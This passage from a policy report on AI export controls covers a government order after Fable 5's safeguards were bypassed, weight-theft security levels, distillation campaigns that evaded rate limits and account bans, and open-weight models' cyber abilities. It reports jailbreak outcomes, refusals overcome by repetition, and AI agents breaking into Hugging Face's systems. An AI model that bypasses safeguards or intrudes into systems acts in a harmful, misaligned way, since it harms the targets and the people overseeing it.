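| Boston | 50 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| Shanghai | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 37 | 170 | 0 |

If the Shenzhen parent sold the company to a German firm, only the last column would change, from 0 to 200, although the same people would be doing the same work in the same offices.

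Location is the easiest test to apply, because a supplier can compare internet and billing addresses automatically. But an engineer in Shanghai can easily defeat it by routing a connection through Munich to show a German internet address. Ownership takes more work to check, but the supplier can do it once for the whole company using registration papers. The difficult cases are minority stakes, nominee owners and resellers. The ownership test doesn't cover individual subscribers, who have no parent company. To check nationality, the supplier needs a document from every user, including those who reach the model through another company's product.

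Developers can restrict access by region or ownership in their own terms of service without waiting for a government order. An ownership test would work better than a location test against the Chinese armed forces, because a front company's staff can work from anywhere. Tests of location, ownership or nationality do little to stop criminals, who may be Americans running a US-owned business at home.

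### How serious the bypass was

The government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that officials said only that a "trusted partner" had found the problem, and that CNN learned it was Amazon. Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

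A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic distinguishes between narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of behaviours. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would be serious because it shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic says can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Testers had not found a universal jailbreak by the end of June, but Anthropic had said at the launch that no model was likely to be completely resistant.

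Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still does not reach anything dangerous. In its view, the Amazon researchers had not got past this safety margin. When Anthropic tested other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

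These results come from Anthropic, the company that most wanted the order lifted, but outsiders could check them because the other models were available. Anthropic also says that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the results are right, withholding Fable 5 did not keep the demonstrated ability from anyone abroad. The government's better argument was that officials who had just learned of one bypass could not be sure it was the only one.

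Anthropic also objected to the process. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair procedure based on technical facts. It argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard were applied to every developer.

The two sides had no agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon finding would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. The framework would be more credible if someone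 other than the model's developer did the scoring.

An order based on nationality was an odd response to a jailbreak, which works equally well for American and foreign criminals. Shutting off access for everyone fit the stated danger better than the order's own terms did, but Anthropic did so only because it could not tell which users were foreign.

### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Anthropic could not give a date for its return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

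By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which affects users everywhere, including the Americans whom the order did not bar.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out Anthropic's side of the agreement in a letter to the company. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before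 a broad release. It also promised prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

These published conditions do not mention checking users' nationality. An export order about foreigners led to an agreement about safety testing. This supports the critics cited in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), who said the government had in effect created a licensing system.

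Politics may also have influenced the order. Fortune (2026) suggested that it might have been less about foreign users than about Anthropic, which President Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company" and which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over its terms of use. But the administration also asked OpenAI, which was not in that dispute, to hold back a model the same month, so concern about powerful cyber models explains at least some of the government's actions, though only Anthropic received an order.

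### Releases to vetted users

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, the company would first release GPT-5.6 Sol as a preview for selected partners. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the administration approved the partners and that a wider release was to follow. OpenAI complied but said it did not want government approval of users to become the long-term default.

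In a vetted release, the supplier refuses everyone it has not approved. This protects much better against hostile states and criminals than blocking certain countries, because the supplier has to know only the customers it lets in, and it can watch a few hundred customers far more closely than a few hundred million. An approved customer can still misuse the model or let an intruder steal its login.

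Controls on foreign access also shut out honest users. Mythos 5 is meant for defenders, who use it to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. On 26 June the government restored access only for American organisations, so a foreign bank or power company in Project Glasswing had to wait longer. Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the public, so during those weeks the order kept it from defenders the company had already vetted. Even after the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to more American and international partners.

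Who does the vetting also matters. Anthropic chose the original Glasswing partners itself and could judge whether they had a defensive use for the model. Government officials may know more about a customer's links to foreign intelligence, but they can also use approval to reward friends or put pressure on the developer. The government had just shown it could take a model off the market in an evening, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could easily refuse it.

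The White House later completed a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that officials do not plan to publish the framework and that it apparently leaves out open-weight models. If so, the review will miss the models that nobody can recall after their release.

### Whether hosted access is an export

Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An American laboratory may need a licence to show a foreign engineer certain designs, even if the designs never leave the building. This explains how an export order could apply to Anthropic's own staff in California.

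Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive. If officials believed that the jailbreak would give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious course was to stop the deemed export before debating the technical details. Export law gives officials broad power to act quickly, and a delay could have let an attacker use the model.

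The main objection is that a person who uses a hosted model never receives it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this access is not a "release", the term export law uses for making technology available to a foreign person. BIS has said that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. The objection is also consistent with BIS's old advice on selling computing power, which WilmerHale calls widely cited guidance on cloud computing.

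The government could instead have based its order on the models' answers. If a model gives a foreign user instructions that are themselves controlled technology, it has clearly released that technology. But the essay points out that the June letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers or identify the controlled technology they might contain. Most of what a public chatbot produces, such as a recipe or a translation, would not be controlled under any theory. An order based on answers would also have to cover text the models had not yet written.

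The essay considers another approach, in which Commerce would have classified the models themselves on the export control list. In June 2026 the list still formally included a classification for model weights, 4E091. However, BIS had promised not to enforce it, and it would not have settled whether answering a question counts as exporting the weights.

The objectors have the better case on the wording of the rules. The government's view makes more practical sense, since someone who can get a model to find a vulnerability has little need for its weights. That is a good reason for Congress to write a law on hosted access, but a weak basis for claiming that rules about shipping goods and sharing designs already cover it. The government withdrew the order after 18 days, so whether those rules cover hosted access is still an open question for the next model.

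The November 2026 rule affects hosted models only through the chips they run on. An American developer that serves Chinese customers from a rented data centre in Malaysia could create a licence requirement there if it uses more than 12 million TPP to serve them. The rule would not apply if the developer served the same customers from Virginia.

### What allied governments objected to

The June order treated British and Russian intelligence officers alike because both were foreign nationals, whereas the Diffusion Rule had at least separated allies from adversaries. Politicians in allied countries responded within days, and many were more worried about how suddenly access had ended than about the jailbreak.

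Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said two days after the order that it was never a good idea to have only one option. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists politicians from rival parties who called for more European control over AI, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. Tom's Hardware reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that some politicians and other prominent figures now described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure. The European Union had launched its plan to depend less on foreign technology earlier in June, so the order strengthened an existing policy.

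Brookings argued that the order also damaged the administration's programme to sell the "full AI technology stack" abroad, because buyers had just learned that Washington could withdraw part of it overnight.

At a closed meeting that month, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models, the Grenada Chronicle reported. The European Union insisted that any solution not discriminate against partners. Few details of the scheme are public, but its designers would have to choose between the same tests. If access depended on where a company had its headquarters, a German firm could give its Indian engineers the model. If it depended on each user's nationality, the firm would have to check the engineers' passports, and Anthropic would again need a way to identify each user.

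## Theft, distillation and open weights

Controls on hosted access work only while the developer holds the only copies of its model's weights and no comparable model is available elsewhere. A foreign user can get around these controls by stealing the weights, training another model on the hosted model's answers (distillation), or downloading an open-weight model that is nearly as good.

| Route | What the user gets | Main cost | What suppliers and governments can still control |
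|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | An exact copy of the weights | Breaking into a guarded network or recruiting an insider | Later versions, and chips to run the copy |
| Distillation | Some of the abilities, in a different model | Many queries, then chips to train the new model | Accounts, the content of answers, and chips |
| Open weights | The published model | Computing power to run it | The decision to publish, then chips and rented computing |

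### Five levels of protection against theft

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels. Each level has a class of attacker that it should stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
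| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a RAND report that the security company's chief executive co-wrote. According to the summary, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal model weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each one. A developer has to defend against all of them, because one successful attack is enough to steal the weights.

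SL5 is still more a goal than a finished specification. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write down its requirements, assumes attackers with a state's infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

Developers do not say publicly which security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker said some weights were still on researchers' own computers and laptops, but expected developers to confine them to data centres. Secrecy about defences is sensible, but it leaves foreign governments and customers unable to judge how likely a theft is.

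Attackers are also improving. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used AI to go from one stolen login to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian espionage group had AI agents rewrite its malware until security products no longer detected it. Both cases suggest that defences that were adequate against a criminal gang in 2024 may not be now, although neither case involved model weights.

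Developers can slow the theft of a model's weights by capping outgoing traffic, because the files are so large. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion weights, according to Epoch AI. At one byte each, they fill a terabyte, which a thief could copy in a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second. With outgoing traffic capped at 1 megabit per second, the same copy would take about 93 days. A low cap is practical on many servers because a model's answers are mostly text and need little bandwidth. The cap does not stop an insider from taking the weights out on a disk.

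Thieves can also take know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that people can pass on some training methods in a short conversation. Whoever learns a method still needs chips to train a model with it, so chip controls matter more in this case than after a theft of finished weights.

### Weights in a foreign data centre

A developer that serves customers from a data centre abroad puts another copy of the model's weights on machines that someone else's technicians can physically access. The host government can seize the machines or order the technicians to cooperate, so it starts with physical access that a foreign intelligence agency would have to work to gain at a data centre in Virginia.

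Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate. Encryption in use, also called confidential computing, keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware that the data centre's own software cannot read:

1. The chip signs a report that identifies it and the software it is running.
2. The developer checks the signature and compares the software with the version it approved.
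3. If they match, the developer sends the decryption key to the protected area.
4. The chip decrypts the weights there and answers requests.

Encryption in use should stop a curious administrator, a thief who takes the disks, or another tenant on the same machine from reading the model's weights. The developer can also withhold the key the next time the machine starts. The encryption won't help if the approved software has a flaw or if one of the developer's staff releases the key. As with location checks, a state laboratory may be able to extract the chip's keys.

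A developer can avoid most of the risk of its weights being stolen abroad by keeping its best models in its own country and answering foreign requests over the internet. But it would lose customers whose laws or security rules require local processing. Customers would also still receive the models' answers, which they could use to train a competing model through distillation.

### Why answers are worth copying

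Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The stronger model (the teacher) answers many questions, and the developer trains the weaker one (the student) to produce similar answers. The developer can also train the student on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word. An outsider usually sees only the text of the teacher's answers, so each answer provides less information, but more queries can partly make up for this.

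Training on a stronger model's answers saves a developer much of the work of finding good answers to hard problems. Suppose a weak model solves a programming problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a strong one solves it half the time. The weak model's developer would need about 1,000 attempts from its own model, and a way to check them, to get one correct solution to train on, but only about two from the strong model. If the strong model's answer includes its reasoning, the weak model also gets an example of every step.

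Copiers can also use the teacher model to grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could help train DeepSeek's own model. Other copiers wanted Claude to write practice tasks.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic published that account on 23 February and also accused two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The same month, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security.

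Lawfare reported Anthropic's first figures for Alibaba, which came from a letter to American lawmakers. Anthropic's later figures, which ThePrint reported in September, were much larger. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes OpenAI's own disclosure, made on 30 September.

| Accuser | Accused | Period or date of disclosure | Exchanges | Accounts or users |
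|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | As above |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | As above |
| Anthropic | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Anthropic | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
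| OpenAI | People linked to Moonshot AI, for a core group of the users | From July 2026 | Not given | Over 15,000 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures should not be added together. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much a company learned, because 150,000 well-chosen questions may be more useful than millions of repetitive ones.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and details in the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax before that company released the model it was training. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's launch. These claims are detailed enough to be credible, but outsiders would need the account logs to check them, and Anthropic has long argued for stricter controls on China.

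In September the US government supported the accusations. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the National Security Agency, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate), probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

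Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But those two American models came out in August and September 2025, long after the original V3 and R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. The advisory's list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

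The advisory claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This is its most important claim for the controls on hosted models. Moonshot would have had little time to do this, because Fable 5 was available for only three days before July, when American and British officials tested Kimi K3. It is still possible, because developers can add such data late in training, and Anthropic reported one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models.

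Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. In July American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times). The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. By September China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to restrict its AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

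The Chinese officials have a point about the law, because distillation is not illegal in itself and the accusations mostly concern breaches of the American companies' terms of service. The White House promised in April to combat the practice, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert copying that amounted to theft. In mid-November the Commerce Department was still referring reporters to statements like his.

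Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into ordinary industry, with Beijing's encouragement. Much of this is done openly. The evidence, which is independent of the American developers, makes large-scale copying hard to doubt, though it does not prove the claims about particular fraudulent accounts.

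### Why limits and bans do not end it

A rate limit restricts how many requests one account can send in a given period. At the peak of the alleged Alibaba campaign, operators sent nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. If Anthropic had allowed each account only 100 requests a day, the operators would have needed about 30,000 accounts. That would cost more, but Anthropic says one proxy network was already running over 20,000 accounts at once. A strict limit would also annoy programmers, whose software can send hundreds of requests in a working day.

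Identity checks fail when one person passes them and another uses the model. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the copiers allegedly bought access from resellers, known as "transfer stations", which mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The American agencies add that some companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among their developers. A copier can also avoid the model maker's service by buying other people's conversations with the model, a route Martindale calls elusive.

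Detection works better because someone copying a model has to send many similar requests. A single request to analyse data carefully looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. Anthropic says that early evidence suggests its newer safeguards cut the data copiers collected by 90% to 99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start.

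If a tenth of 151 million exchanges still got through, the copier would have about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic reported for all three companies in February. Copiers can also switch to another supplier. IBTimes UK relays a report by The Information that Anthropic's defences pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That report relies on anonymous sources and no published records confirm it, but a copier would naturally choose the supplier with the weakest defences. This is why the American agencies want developers and cloud companies to compare what they see.

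The agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected copiers to make them less useful as training data. A developer that suspects the wrong customer would give an honest user worse answers without telling them. The agencies say Chinese companies test the quality of answers to detect such measures. Copiers can also try to get around hidden reasoning, as DeepSeek allegedly did by asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

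Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, since copying on a large scale requires advanced chips. Training the student model does require them, but the teacher model's answers are generated on chips in an American company's data centre. A developer that is short of chips is therefore using that company's chips for some of the most computationally demanding work. Chip controls still limit how capable the student model can become, and Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities.

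### How far open models lag

Anyone who wants to avoid these risks can wait for an open-weight model to catch up. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Epoch AI measured the wait using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average wait was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the closed one.

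In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on cyber abilities alone. One test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Another was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

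| Measure | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, longer for V4-Pro |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. V4-Pro's result in the network attack implies a longer lag, since it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and the simulated networks have no defenders fighting back. The October figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is the newest and suggests that the gap on cyber tasks has not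 closed further.

These measures may make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts that may degrade them.

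The gap is wider on the hardest tasks. American and British officials tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the worst outcome, while the best closed models with their safeguards off did so 20 times on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the development of attacks.

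More worryingly, by late October Epoch AI had used the newer GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding a new flaw, because a published fix shows an attacker where to look, but it is also what a criminal group would want to do.

### What a downloaded model still needs

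V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got it to comply by repeating the request a few times. Someone with the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing. After release, the remaining controls are mainly on computing power, and how much they matter depends on the size of the job.

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could just hold the weights, and 16 would leave room to work. Sixteen H100s have a TPP of about 253,000, which is 2% of the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule on rented computing begins to apply. If those 16 chips can together generate 20,000 tokens a second, they could serve 1,000 people at once at 20 tokens a second each. Serving a million people at once would take 16,000 chips.

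A state that wants to run a model over a whole population's messages needs a lot of computing power, which a chip supplier or cloud company can refuse to provide. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says that large or heavily used open models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests are more effective.

A criminal who wants to break into one company needs far less hardware. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated attack cost about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, also open-weight, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models. Smaller models need even less hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Export rules and customer checks are unlikely to stop someone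 who needs so little hardware.

Controls on an open-weight model therefore work best before its release, and the developer and its government decide whether to release it. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cyber risk. A delay gives defenders time to repair their systems but also keeps a useful tool from them. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

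## Substitution and retaliation by buyers

A customer that downloads an open-weight model almost immediately stops depending on the model's developer, but it still needs chips. If a chip supplier refuses to sell, the customer can look for another supplier, use stockpiled chips or build its own chip industry. Its government can also retaliate by withholding something the supplier's country needs.

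These responses work at different speeds. A ministry can cut off mineral exports by publishing a notice. China's stockpile of foreign memory chips is lasting about two years. Building a competitive chip industry takes much longer. Four years after the first American controls, Huawei's most powerful AI chip has, according to Epoch AI, about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

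### How many AI chips China makes

The market research firm IDC counted about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, put Nvidia's share at 34% and Huawei's at 28%. Alibaba's chip unit had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's chip unit 4% and Hygon 3%. IDC did not say whether it had included smuggled Nvidia chips.

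Unit counts overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's because Huawei's chips are weaker. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that the 2026 chips will have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s worldwide. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range.

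Many of these Ascends also depend on foreign parts. Epoch AI worked out its total from the memory available for each model:

| Ascend model | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | High-bandwidth memory from foreign stockpiles or smugglers | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

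The stockpile dates from the last months of 2024, when Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect. A 910C needs eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips before losses in packaging. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and says that Huawei also obtained about $500 million of silicon wafers from TSMC through a shell company in 2024. Huawei's growth in 2025 is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do alone.

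Companies' own claims need more caution. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reported that Huawei's Eric Xu said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though he admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. According to IDC, Nvidia was still ahead in the first half of the year. Cambricon's target for 2026 is half a million chips, according to Tom's Hardware, but its 5% share amounts to only about 100,000 in six months. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that this forecast is based on orders that Chinese factories can barely keep up with.

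### Lithography, yield and memory

SMIC, the foundry Huawei increasingly relies on, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. It can print finer patterns with older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this slows production and raises costs. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced machines until after 2030.

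SMIC also loses chips to defects. The share of chips that work, called the yield, falls quickly as chips get larger, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same density of defects, an 800-square-millimetre AI chip would have a yield of 0.7 raised to the power 800/137, or about 12%.

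The same formula suggests why Huawei changed its design. The 910C uses two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 uses two of about 400. The yield would be about 18% for the larger pieces and 35% for the smaller ones, so Huawei would get about twice as much usable silicon from each wafer, but each chip has less room for circuits. The 70% is an illustration because SMIC does not publish its yields.

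Memory is currently the tightest limit. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) had already identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck in September 2025. But analysts expect the Chinese manufacturer CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

Even so, Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its total computing power is roughly 200 times as large. By 2028 Nvidia's advantage in memory shrinks to 11 times, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, which leaves a total gap of about 100 times.

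*Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic about the technology and puts Chinese HBM one generation behind the leaders, whereas Epoch AI puts it two behind. But Epoch AI's forecast depends largely on quantity, so better memory would not be enough without many more factories. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with 18 times as many wafers going into Chinese HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would still make only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

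### Beijing's limits on Nvidia

Chinese companies cannot freely import even the Nvidia chips that Washington lets them buy. Beijing began approving H200 imports case by case in August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference.

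By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter China, two people told Reuters, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

Nvidia's reported sales seem too low for the 600,000 figure to be right, at least if the chips were all sold in one quarter. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Divided among 600,000 chips, that is $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either the count is too high, or Nvidia recorded most of the chip sales in another quarter or has not yet recorded them.

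Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, at a list price of over $35 billion. Much of the switch to Chinese chips seems to be due to availability rather than preference, since companies satisfied with Huawei's chips would be unlikely to spend this much on Nvidia's.

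### Models trained and run on Chinese chips

When a company says it trained a model on Chinese chips, it may mean only part of the training. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, is the most demanding stage. Later training and everyday use are easier to run on weaker chips.

The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was possible. The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. A standard approximation gives the number of operations as six times the active weights times the tokens:

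6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which suggests they were Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar. Cunningham estimates that training would take about 33 days on 50,000 of these. The claim is therefore plausible, but no outsider can verify it, and Meituan has not published the training time. LongCat ranks well below the best American models in independent tests.

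The evidence on DeepSeek V4 is weaker. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's chips for some of the training, but Huawei has not said which stage. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder reportedly said that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham thinks these could serve DeepSeek's current users and handle much of the later training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek used them for pre-training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had earlier tried to train another model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers present, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

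Cunningham's comparison of the chips helps explain this pattern. One Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five of Huawei's Ascend chips in inference, but eight to ten in training. He estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips would take about 49 days to pre-train a model on the scale of Kimi K3, compared with five days for 50,000 GB300s. A government that only wants to run an existing model can therefore replace Nvidia's chips much sooner than a developer trying to train the best model.

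Large Chinese sites are still small by American standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts that at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. DeepSeek reportedly plans a much bigger site with Huawei chips. It could draw about a gigawatt and begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, which relies on unnamed sources.

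### Rare earths and other minerals

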